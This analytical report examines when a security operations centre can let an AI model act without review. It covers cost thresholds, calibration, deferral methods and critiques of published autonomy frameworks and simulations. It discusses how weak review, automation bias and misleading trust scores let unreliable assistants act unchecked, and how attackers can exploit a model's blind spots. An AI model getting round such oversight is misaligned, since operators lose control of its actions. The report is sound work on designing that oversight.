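A centre that delegates loses L whenever the assistant is wrong. A centre that reviews pays r every time, and still loses L when the assistant is wrong and the reviewer misses it:

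cost of delegating = (1 − p) × L

cost of reviewing = r + (1 − p) × m × L

These formulas assume that reviewers never overturn correct output. Delegating is then cheaper when a review costs more than the losses it can be expected to prevent:

(1 − p) × (1 − m) × L < r

Rearranging gives the delegation threshold:

p > 1 − r / ((1 − m) × L)

Suppose a review costs $10 of an analyst's time and reviewers miss 20% of the assistant's errors. If wrongly blocking an internet address costs $200, the threshold is 1 − 10/160, or 0.9375. If wrongly isolating a production server costs $50,000, the threshold is 1 − 10/40,000, or 0.99975. The assistant in the earlier example was right on 95% of blocks and 60% of isolations, so it is just accurate enough to block addresses without review but far from accurate enough to isolate servers.

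When a missed attack does more damage, the two thresholds move in opposite directions. The escalation threshold falls towards 0, because weaker signs of an attack justify an investigation, while the threshold for letting the assistant close alerts alone rises towards 1. They amount to the same rule only when the task is closing alerts and an investigation always costs r and never misses an attack. An alert is then worth investigating when its probability of being an attack exceeds r/L, which is also the highest error rate at which delegating the closure is worthwhile.

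L is an average, so a few very costly errors can dominate it. Wrongly closing a duplicate alert usually costs little, say $1. But if one wrong closure in 20 hides a separate attack that costs $50,000, the average loss is about $2,500 and the threshold is 0.995. An assistant that is right about duplicates 99% of the time would not meet that threshold.

Delay, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If waiting for a review during a ransomware attack lets the attack spread and adds $5,000 to the expected loss, the cost of reviewing an isolation rises from $10 to $5,010, and the threshold falls from 0.99975 to about 0.875.

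The assumption that reviewers never overturn correct output also matters more than it may seem. Let f be the share of correct proposals that reviewers reject and K the loss from each rejection. The threshold becomes

p > ((1 − m) × L − r) / ((1 − m) × L + f × K)

If reviewers reject 5% of correct isolations, and each rejection costs $50,000 because it leaves an attacker active, the threshold for isolation drops from 0.99975 to about 0.94. A centre that ignores this under-reliance will set its thresholds too high, especially where rejecting a correct action is expensive.

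### Why a careless reviewer lowers the threshold

A reviewer who approves nearly everything at a glance prevents few losses, so the review is worth less and the delegation threshold falls. If reviewers miss 90% of errors instead of 20%, the threshold for isolating servers drops from 0.99975 to 0.998. An assistant that is right 99.9% of the time then meets the threshold, with no change in the assistant or the servers.

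The expected cost per proposal is $50 if the centre delegates to this assistant, $55 if the careless analyst reviews it, and $20 if a careful one does. Delegation is therefore cheaper than careless review, but the centre would save more by improving its reviews. If reviewers miss more than 99.98% of errors, the threshold falls below zero and even an assistant that is always wrong would meet it, because review would cost more than the losses it prevents.

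The delegation threshold therefore compares delegation with the review a centre actually has, and meeting it does not guarantee safety. A centre should measure m before using the formula, for instance by planting wrong proposals among the real ones and counting how many the analysts approve. Automation bias raises m, so a team that trusts its assistant too much will calculate a threshold that is too easy to meet.

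### When a person should do the task alone

Delegating and reviewing are not the only options, since an analyst can also do the task without the assistant. If the work costs h and the analyst is wrong with probability e, the expected cost is h + e × L. Suppose that the analyst's time costs $40 and that the analyst is wrong in 1% of cases. The expected costs per case are then:

| Task | Assistant's reliability | Delegate | Review | Person alone |
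|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address | 95% | $10 | $12 | $42 |
| Isolate a server | 60% | $20,000 | $4,010 | $540 |
| Isolate a server | 99% | $500 | $110 | $540 |
| Isolate a server | 99.99% | $5 | $11 | $540 |

At 60% reliability, reviewing the assistant's proposals to isolate servers costs about seven times as much as having the analyst work alone. The assistant makes so many errors that even a reviewer who catches 80% of them lets through more than the analyst would have made. A centre that compares only delegation and review would choose review, even though working alone is cheaper. With these figures, review becomes cheaper than working alone only when the assistant is right more than about 94.7% of the time.

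The figures depend on the analyst being better at doing the task than at checking it, which is plausible when a review takes a quarter as long as the task and the assistant's answer is already on the screen. If the analyst reviewed each case by investigating it from the beginning, m would fall and r would rise towards the full cost of the work.

### How much evidence a threshold needs

If an assistant's true error rate is e, the probability that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/e. After n cases without an error, a centre can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

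The threshold for blocking addresses allows an error rate of 6.25%, so a centre needs about 3 ÷ 0.0625 = 48 blocks with no errors. The threshold for isolating servers allows 0.025%, so the centre needs about 12,000 isolations with no errors. At 20 proposed isolations a month, as in the earlier example, that would take 50 years. The required number is roughly 3 × (1 − m) × L / r, so it grows in proportion to the loss.

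Forty-eight cases is also the minimum, and it is enough only if the assistant makes no errors. A single error raises the requirement to about 76 cases. An assistant that is right 95% of the time should pass, but it has only about a 9% chance of getting 48 cases right in a row. If it makes errors in 5% of cases, the centre needs roughly 800 cases to show with 95% confidence that its reliability is above 93.75%.

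These counts assume that someone knows the right answer in every case. An analyst's approval is weaker evidence, because reviewers sometimes record wrong proposals as correct. If they miss 20% of errors, the requirements rise to about 60 blocks and 15,000 isolations. A centre also gathers less evidence once it delegates, because nobody checks the results unless it continues to review a sample.

### What breaks the estimate

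A centre can skip the counting and use the assistant's own confidence as p only if that confidence is calibrated. This means that the assistant is right on 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90%, and likewise at other confidence levels. Suppose an assistant reports 99.98% confidence in its isolations but is right on 97% of them. The centre would expect to lose $10 per delegated isolation but would actually lose an average of $1,500.

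Developers can correct miscalibrated scores by fitting a curve that converts each score into the frequency with which the predicted event occurred, using cases with known answers that the model did not learn from. Chowdhury and Tanvir fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of one attack detector. For another they used isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never falls. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple type of statistical model, tend to give probabilities that are too extreme but rank cases in roughly the right order, so users can still find a good cut-off by trying several on real data. Both remedies require evidence, and a centre needs thousands of cases with a score of 99.98% to check that the score is accurate.

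Rare attacks cause a further problem. A model that learned from data in which 40% of events were attacks will give probabilities that are far too high on a network where one event in 1,000 is an attack. Elkan derived a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

new odds = old odds × (odds of an attack on the live network ÷ odds of an attack in the training data)

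A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.001 and dividing by 0.67 gives odds of about 0.013, or a probability of 1.3%, which is below the escalation threshold of 9%. The correction assumes that attacks look the same in both places, and that harmless events do too.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, shows that a small error rate can produce more false alarms than analysts can check. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day handles about 120 million packets (small units of data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of them would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst could examine 12 alerts an hour, the centre would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Judging packets one by one is close to the worst case, and Erbacher says the problem is smaller for detectors that judge whole sessions.

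Because attacks are rare, an assistant's overall reliability is also a poor guide to whether it can recognise them. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, an assistant that closes every alert is right 99.99% of the time, and a test on 12,000 alerts will probably contain only one or two attacks. To show that the assistant misses fewer than 10% of attacks, a centre needs a sample with about 30 attacks, all of them caught. It would have to collect about 300,000 alerts to find that many, or add simulated attacks, which may not resemble real ones.

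Every estimate is also based on past cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists broken sensors and gradual drift in the data among the reasons new cases stop resembling the ones a model learned from. In a SOC, a supplier may also replace the model behind the assistant, and a record of 12,000 correct isolations would then describe only the old model.

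Reviewers' performance can also change, sometimes within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they judged healthy, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If security analysts' specificity fell similarly, they would raise more false alarms by the end of a shift and might wrongly reject more proposals.

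The calculation treats cases as independent, but errors often come in groups. If 9,000 of 12,000 test cases come from one misconfigured rule that keeps firing, those 9,000 provide little more evidence than a handful would. Errors that occur together can also cause a larger total loss than the same errors would separately. Wrongly isolating one of ten servers may only slow the company's website, but if the assistant isolates all ten within a minute for the same mistaken reason, the site goes offline.

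Correlation between the assistant's errors and the reviewer's is just as damaging, since a subtle attack may fool both. If the assistant makes ten errors, nine costing $5,000 each and one costing $455,000, the average loss L is $50,000. A reviewer who catches only eight of the small errors has a miss rate m of 0.2, but prevents just $40,000 of the $500,000 in losses, or 8%. Using the average m and the average L would give 80%, which is ten times too high.

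Attackers make this worse because they choose the cases. Hendrickx and colleagues mention inputs built deliberately to mislead a model. An assistant may be right 99.98% of the time because it fails on only one kind of alert, which has been rare so far. If an attacker discovers that weakness and exploits only that, the assistant's reliability on that attacker's alerts is zero. No number of past cases rules this out, because the rule of three assumes that future cases come from the same source as the sample. Random checks on alerts that the assistant closed help a little, since an attacker cannot predict which ones an analyst will open.

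### Chow's reject rule

The delegation threshold resembles a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Chow allowed the classifier to abstain, or reject a case, at a fixed cost. The rule has three steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each possible answer.
2. Find the answer with the lowest expected loss.
3. Give that answer if its expected loss is below the cost of rejecting, and otherwise reject the case.

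For two categories, with a loss of 1 for an error and a loss of c, below 0.5, for rejecting, the classifier rejects whenever the probability of the positive category is between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier answers "positive" only above 0.8 and "negative" only below 0.2. Above 0.8, the exact probability doesn't affect the decision, so 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "positive".

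Setting c to r / ((1 − m) × L) turns Chow's rule into the delegation threshold. Chow applied the rule to each case, while the calculations above used one reliability for a whole task. Suppose the assistant proposes 100 blocks and is 99% reliable on 80 of them and 79% reliable on the other 20, an average of 95%. Delegating all 100 costs $1,000, reviewing all 100 costs $1,200, and delegating the 80 while reviewing the 20 costs $528. The saving depends on confidence scores that separate the two groups correctly.

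Some centres can't say how bad a rejection is relative to an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that this is hard when the two have different units, such as patients harmed and minutes spent. They analyse two alternatives. One sets a maximum average loss on the cases the classifier accepts and accepts as many as it can within that limit. The other sets a minimum share of cases to accept and minimises the loss on them. The second suits a SOC whose analysts can review only 200 of 4,000 alerts a day, because the assistant has to handle the other 95%. Franc and colleagues prove that both alternatives lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which ranks cases by expected loss and rejects those above a cut-off. A centre can therefore use a threshold without weighing rejections against errors, though it must still choose the maximum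 loss or the minimum share.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. In a SOC, this could mean a stricter threshold for closing alerts than for escalating them, which would make sense anyway given the difference in costs.

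Confidence scores also reveal only some of the cases that a model should reject. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the model can't separate the possible answers, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. Many common models estimate how probable each answer is but not how familiar the case is, so they can be very confident about something entirely new, as a new method of attack may be. Detecting novelty takes a second model that learns what the training data looked like and rejects cases that don't resemble it.

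### Learning to defer

Chow's fixed cost of rejecting takes no account of who receives the rejected case. Learning to defer replaces it with an estimate of how well a particular person would do. In the version by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the developers need a set of past cases with the correct answer and the expert's answer to each. The algorithm then works as follows:

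1. Give the model one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer".
2. On every training case, adjust the model to raise the output for the correct answer.
3. If the expert was right on that case, also raise the output for "defer".
4. On a new case, choose the highest output. If it is "defer", pass the case to the expert.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this procedure leads to the best possible rule when all errors cost the same, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. For example, if the analyst is right on 80% of similar alerts, the model answers when it is 85% sure that an alert is harmless and defers to the analyst when it is only 70% sure. When the expected cost of asking the expert is the same for every case, the problem reduces to Chow's.

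Training the model and the deferral rule together helps when the model is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, with an expert who makes no errors on the larger group. A simple model trained to fit both groups does badly on both, but if the expert handles the larger group, the model only has to fit the smaller one. In a SOC, the assistant might specialise in the alerts that analysts find hardest.

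In this set-up, deferring means the expert decides without the assistant, which avoids the automation bias that can affect a reviewer. But few centres will have the necessary records for rare attacks.

The original method treats the expert's accuracy as fixed. Mou and colleagues instead give the model a running record of whether the expert was right on recently deferred cases, so that it defers less when the expert's accuracy drops. Their system outperformed standard learning to defer on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts were simulated. In a SOC, it may take weeks to learn whether an analyst closed an alert correctly, which is too late for the model to defer less while the analyst is tired.

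The deferral rule can also change how well people perform. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three deferral methods handed cases from rare categories to people far more often than cases from common ones. When the methods deferred about a tenth of chest X-rays overall, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a condition that made up about 3% of the training data. The researchers then asked 226 people without special training to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Participants were right on 72% of smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but on only 62% when nine in ten were. They may have come to doubt their judgement after giving the same answer many times in a row, though the researchers call their evidence for this exploratory.

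The participants were lay people judging galaxies without feedback, so the size of the effect may not carry over to security analysts. The result is still a reason to measure m on the cases an assistant actually passes to reviewers, because a test on a balanced sample could overstate the reviewers' performance.

Workload has a similar effect on the other quantities. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of deferring as varying with the state of the system when experts have limited capacity. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models an expert who at first improves with practice and then declines with fatigue, so each deferred case affects how well the expert handles the next. In a SOC, r and m therefore depend partly on the threshold. A stricter threshold sends more proposals to the same analysts, who then have less time for each and miss more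 errors. After changing its threshold, a centre has to recalculate it using figures measured under the new workload.

### Fixed prohibitions for catastrophic losses

Some losses seem unsuited to this arithmetic. An assistant that deletes a company's backups or shuts down a hospital's network may do damage that nobody can undo. One could object that a centre should forbid the assistant to take such actions alone, rather than calculate a threshold for them.

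A fixed prohibition has several advantages over a threshold based on expected cost. Expected cost averages over many cases, but a company bankrupted by one error can't make up the loss in later ones. The estimate of p is also least reliable where it matters most. Suppose a centre believes that its assistant is right 99.99% of the time on isolations, but there is a 1% chance that the tests were flawed and the true figure is 90%. The overall probability of an error is then about 0.11%, mostly because of the possibility that the tests were flawed. That is eleven times what the centre believed and more than four times what the threshold allows. A prohibition is also harder to bend, because everyone can see when it is broken, whereas a manager who wants to delegate can lower the estimate of L until the assistant qualifies.

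The formula already leads to a prohibition in many of these cases. With a loss of $50 million and the same review as before, the threshold is 0.99999975. By the rule of three, showing that the assistant meets it would take 12 million cases without an error. No centre can collect that evidence, so the assistant cannot qualify. A company that fears ruin can also give very large losses extra weight or limit the loss it will risk, which will make the result stricter still.

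Forbidding the assistant to act doesn't remove the risk, because people make mistakes and take time. If ransomware is encrypting a hospital's records at three in the morning, waiting for an analyst can cause harm as irreversible as that of a wrong shutdown. A rule against the assistant shutting systems down reduces the risk of a wrong shutdown but increases the risk of harm from delay, and the hospital can only tell which is more likely by comparing them.

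That reply is convincing for actions where delay is also dangerous, but much weaker for actions that can wait. Nobody needs to delete backups within seconds, so prohibiting the assistant from doing so does almost no harm and protects against errors in every estimate above. Isolating a server is harder to classify, but a centre can sometimes restrict the action instead of banning or fully delegating it. It might let the assistant isolate one server for ten minutes while calling an analyst, but require approval for a second. The time limit reduces L, and the one-server limit prevents a repeated error from taking down the whole network.

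## Frameworks and simulations that assign autonomy by task

An autonomy scale ranges from a person doing everything to the AI acting alone. At an intermediate step, a security centre might let its assistant isolate one server for ten minutes but require approval to isolate a second. Several research groups have proposed ways of matching security tasks to the right step, and some have tried them on simulated attacks or public datasets.

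### Five levels and a formula

Mohsin and colleagues adapted their scale from an engineering standard that defines six levels of driving automation. Theirs has five levels, and each corresponds to a range of A, a number for the assistant's autonomy:

| Level | A | What the AI does | What analysts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Nothing | Read logs, block addresses and isolate machines by hand |
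| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Scores alerts and recommends actions | Make every decision |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Prepares responses and waits for approval of critical ones | Approve or reject |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates infected machines | Supervise, and step in when the AI reports uncertainty or a new pattern |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Contains whole attacks, starts the recovery and updates its own detection models | Audit the results and set policy |

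The level descriptions are more useful than the numbers, because a score of 0.65 or 0.85 falls between two levels and 0.4 belongs to both Level 1 and Level 2. The article's Level 2 example is a tool that isolates ordinary machines automatically but needs an analyst's approval to isolate a critical server. Under this report's definition of delegation, the centre has delegated only the first action, so assigning one level to the whole tool hides the most important distinction.

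The formula for autonomy is

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R) × (1 − T)

where C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is trust, all between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much complexity and risk count. Human involvement, H, is whatever remains: H = 1 − A. Trust is itself a weighted sum,

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

where E is how well the system explains itself, P is its past performance, U is its uncertainty, and the three weights add up to 1. Mohsin and colleagues expect T to grow with experience. A new malware detector might only observe at first, then begin to act once the centre has confirmed its accuracy.

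### How much trust the formula requires

To find how much trust a given level of autonomy requires, one can solve the first formula for T:

T ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / (λ₁C + λ₂R)

A negative result means that the task requires no trust at all. With both weights set to 0.5, the requirements for an easy, safe task and a difficult, dangerous one are:

| Autonomy wanted | Trust required if C and R are 0.2 | Trust required if C and R are 0.9 |
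|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

For most levels of autonomy, the dangerous task requires more trust, which agrees with the delegation threshold derived from expected cost, but the amount of trust required does not agree. When the two weights add up to 1, the required trust never exceeds A, so a trust score of 0.8 is enough for Level 3 on any task, however dangerous. The expected-cost calculation required a reliability of 0.9375 for blocking an address and 0.99975 for isolating a production server. Wrongly isolating the server cost 250 times as much as wrongly blocking the address, and a risk score capped at 1 leaves little room for such a difference.

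The weights are another problem because Mohsin and colleagues require only that each lie between 0 and 1. If both weights are 0.1, autonomy is at least 0.8 on every task, even with no trust. If both weights are 1, a task with complexity and risk each at 0.9 and trust at 0.2 has an autonomy of −0.44 and a human involvement of 1.44, although both values are supposed to stay between 0 and 1. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 would prevent both results.

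Full trust (T) always leads to full autonomy, whatever the task's complexity and risk. T depends on more than the assistant's reliability. If it measured reliability alone, the rule would be defensible, because an assistant that never errs causes no losses even when the stakes are high.

### Why a good explanation can raise autonomy too far

Suppose an assistant is right about isolating servers 60% of the time (P = 0.6), its uncertainty is 0.5 and its explanations score 0.3. If the three components of trust have equal weight, T is 0.47. With complexity and risk both at 0.9 and weights of 0.5, autonomy is 0.52. This is Level 2, so the assistant has to ask before isolating a critical server. If the developers then improve the explanations until they score 0.9, T rises to 0.67 and autonomy to 0.70. The assistant now qualifies for Level 3 and may isolate servers without asking, although it is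 still right only 60% of the time.

Uncertainty (U) can mislead in the same way. If the centre takes U from the assistant's own confidence, an assistant that is confidently wrong gets a low U, and the formula raises its autonomy.

Explanations may help analysts catch errors, but only if an analyst reads them before the action takes place, and at Level 3 nobody does. In the expected-cost calculation, an explanation that helps reviewers catch more errors or check faster makes review more worthwhile and so raises the delegation threshold. The formula instead counts a clear explanation in favor of skipping review.

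Mohsin and colleagues also use T, for trust, in three senses. They define it as an analyst's confidence in the AI, calculate it from properties of the system, and list it for three tasks as the "required trust level to enable safe AI delegation". In that list, autonomy and required trust are both high for blocking a known malicious address, medium for sorting phishing emails with human review, and low for investigating a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that nobody has yet fixed).

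The entry for the zero-day investigation fits the formula, because an assistant with an autonomy of 0.1 to 0.3 needs little trust. The entry for blocking fits only near full autonomy, because the formula requires no trust for a simple, safe task at an autonomy of 0.8. The list changes the task and the autonomy together, so it can't show which task demands a more reliable assistant. When both tasks have an autonomy of 0.8, the formula reverses the list's order, requiring trust of 0.78 for the investigation and none for blocking. A manager who read the list as minimum standards could conclude that a mediocre assistant is good enough to investigate zero-day attacks.

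The formula leaves out review quality and delay, both of which affected the delegation threshold. H is the same whether the analyst opens the logs or approves everything at a glance. Harm from waiting lowered the delegation threshold for isolating a server, but in this formula a higher R always leads to more human control.

The framework is still useful for its vocabulary and as a reminder to set autonomy task by task, but its numbers are not a sound basis for letting an assistant act alone.

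### CyberAlly on a simulated port

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's language models. They used it on a cyber range, a closed network where teams practise attack and defence. The range simulated a shipping port with 55 virtual machines. In each exercise, four attackers faced ten defenders. The attack scenarios were falsifying depth readings for the shipping channel, taking over the conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and disrupting the automated trains that bring the ore to the port.

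Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CyberAlly*, describe how the assistant handles an alert:

1. It removes alerts that are nearly identical to earlier ones.
2. It compares each remaining alert with the 15 most similar alerts on record and classifies it as benign or suspicious.
3. It discards the benign alerts.
4. For each suspicious alert, it looks up related facts about the network, the current exercise and earlier exercises.
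5. It posts a summary, a recommended action and an explanation in the defenders' chat channel, where a person decides whether to open a case.

The filtering accounts for most of the reduction in workload. One two-day exercise produced more than 60,000 alerts. About 2,500 remained once the researchers excluded background noise, and 210 once they removed duplicates.

Mohsin and colleagues report large improvements:

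| Measure | Before | With CyberAlly |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 70% | 35% |
| Time to investigate | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Average time to respond | 8 hours | 90 minutes |
| Tickets created automatically | 10% | 75% |

They describe no control group that faced the same attacks without the assistant, and they don't explain which exercises or teams the "before" figures come from. Defenders who had seen the port's network in an earlier exercise would have become faster anyway, and attackers may have chosen easier or harder methods from one event to the next. The assistant had also learned from two years of simulated incidents, including data from five exercises on the range, so it may have had far more information about this network than it would have about a company's network on its first day there.

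The drop in false positives doesn't show how many attacks the assistant missed. If 100 alerts include 30 real attacks, and the 70% and 35% are shares of the alerts that reach analysts, a filter that keeps all 30 attacks has to remove 54 of the 70 false alarms to reach 35%. But a filter that keeps only 20 attacks and 11 false alarms also reaches about 35%, while losing a third of the attacks. Mohsin and colleagues don't report the number of missed attacks, which would distinguish the two cases.

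Kim and colleagues tested the filter on recorded alerts, repeatedly training it on nine tenths of them and testing it on the rest. Its recall, the share of relevant alerts it recognised, ranged from 0.968 to 0.9997, depending on how heavily they weighted malicious alerts. If recall refers to suspicious alerts, the lower figure means the filter would have discarded about three in a hundred suspicious alerts before anyone saw them. The higher figures may be too favourable, because identical alerts could have appeared in both the training and test data if the researchers duplicated malicious alerts before dividing the data.

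Closing an alert is also an autonomous action. Mohsin and colleagues place CyberAlly at Level 2 because it needed approval for major actions such as restarting a service, but it closed alerts on its own when it judged them benign. Errors in closing alerts stay hidden longest, so the assistant had the most freedom on the task where analysts were least likely to discover its mistakes.

According to the article, trust grew during the exercises. Analysts verified everything at first, then let the assistant handle routine work once it had proved accurate, and by the last scenario it managed most routine tasks alone. Mohsin and colleagues describe no questionnaire, no count of accepted and rejected recommendations and no planted errors, so their account would fit either a team whose trust was becoming better calibrated or one that was becoming complacent. They mention that analysts reversed some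 unintended blocks, so at least some checking continued. They also call misclassifications rare but give no number.

The exercises also didn't test the formula. The article gives no values of complexity, risk or trust for any of the scenarios, and the decisions to extend CyberAlly's autonomy appear to have been judgement calls. The case shows that a team can work with such an assistant and widen its permissions step by step, but not that the assistant caused the improvement or that the permissions were right.

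A later paper from an overlapping group suggests that reliability remained a problem. In *DEFENGRAPH*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2026) write that language models are still of limited reliability in fast-changing, high-stakes situations because they invent facts, reason poorly about time and know too little about the system they are defending. Their assistant also uses linked facts about the network and current events. They evaluated it in a cyber-defence setting, using data from exercises that simulated attacks on critical infrastructure.

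### Dividing tasks by how familiar they are

Another approach assigns autonomy by how familiar a case is to the AI, not by a risk score. *A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) proposes automated, augmented and collaborative modes of work. A component called the rejector scores each new case for familiarity. If the score is above a cut-off, a classifier identifies the threat and responds without human help. Otherwise, an analyst receives the case with the reason for the deferral and the classifier's probabilities. If the analyst still can't decide, they investigate with another AI component, the collaborator, until there is enough evidence.

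A choice between only delegating and reviewing works badly for a new kind of attack that neither the assistant nor the reviewer recognises. Review is then of little use, so the expected-cost formula favours delegation. Tariq and colleagues would instead use the collaborative mode, spending more time on the case so that the reviewer misses fewer errors.

They tested the idea on several benchmark datasets, including KDDCup99, a collection of network traffic. They divided its attack types into five that the AI had learned, ten that only the human expert might know and seven that neither knew. The classifier alone scored 33.4% on the whole set. Adding the expert raised the score to 35.2%, and adding collaboration raised it to as much as 96.2%.

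These figures follow almost entirely from how Tariq and colleagues built the test. If they held back a fifth of the familiar cases for testing, as their 80–20 split implies, about 34% of the test cases were familiar to the AI, 3% were familiar only to the expert and 63% were familiar to neither. The expert could therefore add only about three percentage points, while collaboration could add up to 63, depending on whether they set its success rate at 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. They also simulated the experts and chose what each one knew.

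In a smaller test, copies of GPT-4 played both the AI collaborator and three analysts with different levels of experience. The best result on unfamiliar attacks was 85.7%, or six out of seven, as there was one sample of each attack type. Because the same model played both roles, the test could hardly show whether people know things the AI does not. Mohsin and colleagues write that a later prototype reduced missed attacks while analysts kept control of novel cases, but they give no figures.

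Familiarity is also an incomplete guide to what an assistant should do alone. An attack on the server that handles online orders may be of a very familiar type, so the rejector would pass it to the classifier, even though isolating that server by mistake would be expensive. The cut-off comes from the training data and does not reflect the harm an error would do. A centre could combine the two methods by sending unfamiliar cases to a person and applying the delegation threshold only to the rest. That would also make the threshold safer, because an assistant's record is most informative about cases similar to those in it.

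### Automation and human work as separate dimensions

Mohsin and colleagues' formula assumes that every increase in autonomy reduces human involvement by the same amount. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Humans and Automation*, treat the two as separate. Their SOC Automation Matrix, which they developed from a literature review, has four quadrants that combine high or low automation with high or low human involvement. The quadrant with high automation and high human involvement cannot exist if H = 1 − A.

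In practice, automation can create work that nobody would have attempted by hand. For example, an assistant might collect and link thousands of log entries in seconds, and a senior analyst might then spend an hour on the result.

Tilbury and Flowerday also separate the degree of automation, meaning how many of a centre's processes are automated, from its level, meaning how much each automated process may do alone. A centre has a high degree and a low level if its tools help with detection, triage and response but only make recommendations. It has a low degree and a high level if it automates only the blocking of addresses but lets that run without approval. A statement such as "our SOC is 70% automated" could describe either centre, so a manager can learn very little about the risk from it.

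Their advice is to use higher levels of automation for well-defined processes and for threats that are well understood and less severe, and to keep analysts in charge of ambiguous ones. The criteria are familiarity and potential harm, so a centre following this advice would automate the blocking of a known address and leave a zero-day investigation to people. The advice doesn't cover cases where the two criteria conflict, such as ransomware, which is often well understood but also severe. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend deciding case by case how far AI should act in incident response, so a centre would still need to estimate the potential harm itself.

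They also warn about vendors that compete on low false-negative rates. A vendor that wants to miss no attacks has little reason to make its detector more selective, so analysts receive more alerts than they can handle.

### Three cut-offs in place of analysts

The simulation by Chowdhury and Tanvir shows how large that trade-off can be. It concerns the escalation threshold, not the delegation threshold. They used UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of labelled network traffic, and treated each record in its test portion as one alert. Two detection models, a logistic regression and a random forest (which combines many decision trees), gave every alert a probability of being an attack. Chowdhury and Tanvir then compared three ways of presenting the result to an analyst, each represented by a fixed rule:

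- **Baseline:** the analyst sees only the predicted label, and escalates when the raw probability is at least 0.5.
- **Misaligned:** the analyst sees the raw probability, trusts it too much, and escalates only at 0.7 or above.
- **Aligned:** the analyst sees a corrected probability, a warning when it is uncertain and a recommendation based on costs, and escalates at about 0.09 or above.

The total loss counts 10 for each missed attack and 1 for each false alarm, the same costs that lead to the cut-off of 0.09:

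| Model | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

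The aligned rule has by far the lowest loss with both models. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe the reduction as "orders of magnitude", which somewhat overstates it, since the loss falls to about a sixth of the baseline with logistic regression and a fifteenth with the random forest. They report the same general pattern when a missed attack counts between 5 and 20 times as much as a false alarm.

They also conclude that the misaligned display worsens results, but only the logistic regression supports this. With the random forest, the stricter cut-off missed 109 more attacks than the baseline but avoided 4,353 false alarms, so its loss was slightly lower.

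No analysts took part in the simulation. It assumes that people who see a raw probability will escalate at 0.7 and that people who see the recommendation will always follow it. A study of trust would have to test whether the display changes behaviour in this way. The simulation does show that a cut-off of 0.09 suits these costs much better than 0.5 or 0.7, as the formula predicts.

It also can't separate the effect of correcting the probabilities from the effect of lowering the cut-off, because the aligned rule does both. A fourth rule that applied the 0.09 cut-off to the raw probabilities would have shown how much the correction contributed. A rule that escalates every alert would also have been a useful comparison. It misses no attacks and incurs a penalty of one unit for each harmless alert, so it would have had a lower total penalty than the aligned rule with logistic regression if the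 test data contained fewer than 43,256 harmless alerts.

The aligned rule includes a safety override that escalates any highly uncertain alert, even if its probability is below the cut-off. Chowdhury and Tanvir define high uncertainty as a corrected probability between 0.45 and 0.55. The rule already escalates these alerts because they are far above the cut-off of 0.09, so the override never changes a decision. It could matter only if the cut-off were above 0.45, which would require a missed attack to cost less than about 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. To protect against close calls, the override would need to cover probabilities just below 0.09.

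The extra false alarms may also do more harm than the simulation assumes. With logistic regression, the aligned rule produced 7,437 more false alarms than the baseline. At 12 alerts an hour, the rate in Erbacher's example, one analyst would need about 620 hours to check them. The simulation assigns each false alarm a penalty of one unit and assumes that analysts catch every escalated attack. But analysts with 57% more false alarms to check could start to skim and miss some of the attacks that the lower cut-off sent to them.

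Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with human participants but left it for future work, citing limited resources and the need for ethical approval. In it, 25 students and 15 practitioners would judge the same alerts with all three displays, and the researchers would record their decisions, the time they took and optional confidence ratings. They plan to compare those ratings with how often the participants were right, which would measure how well people judge their own decisions. Measuring whether participants trust the detector to the right degree would also require asking them how often they expect its recommendations to be correct.

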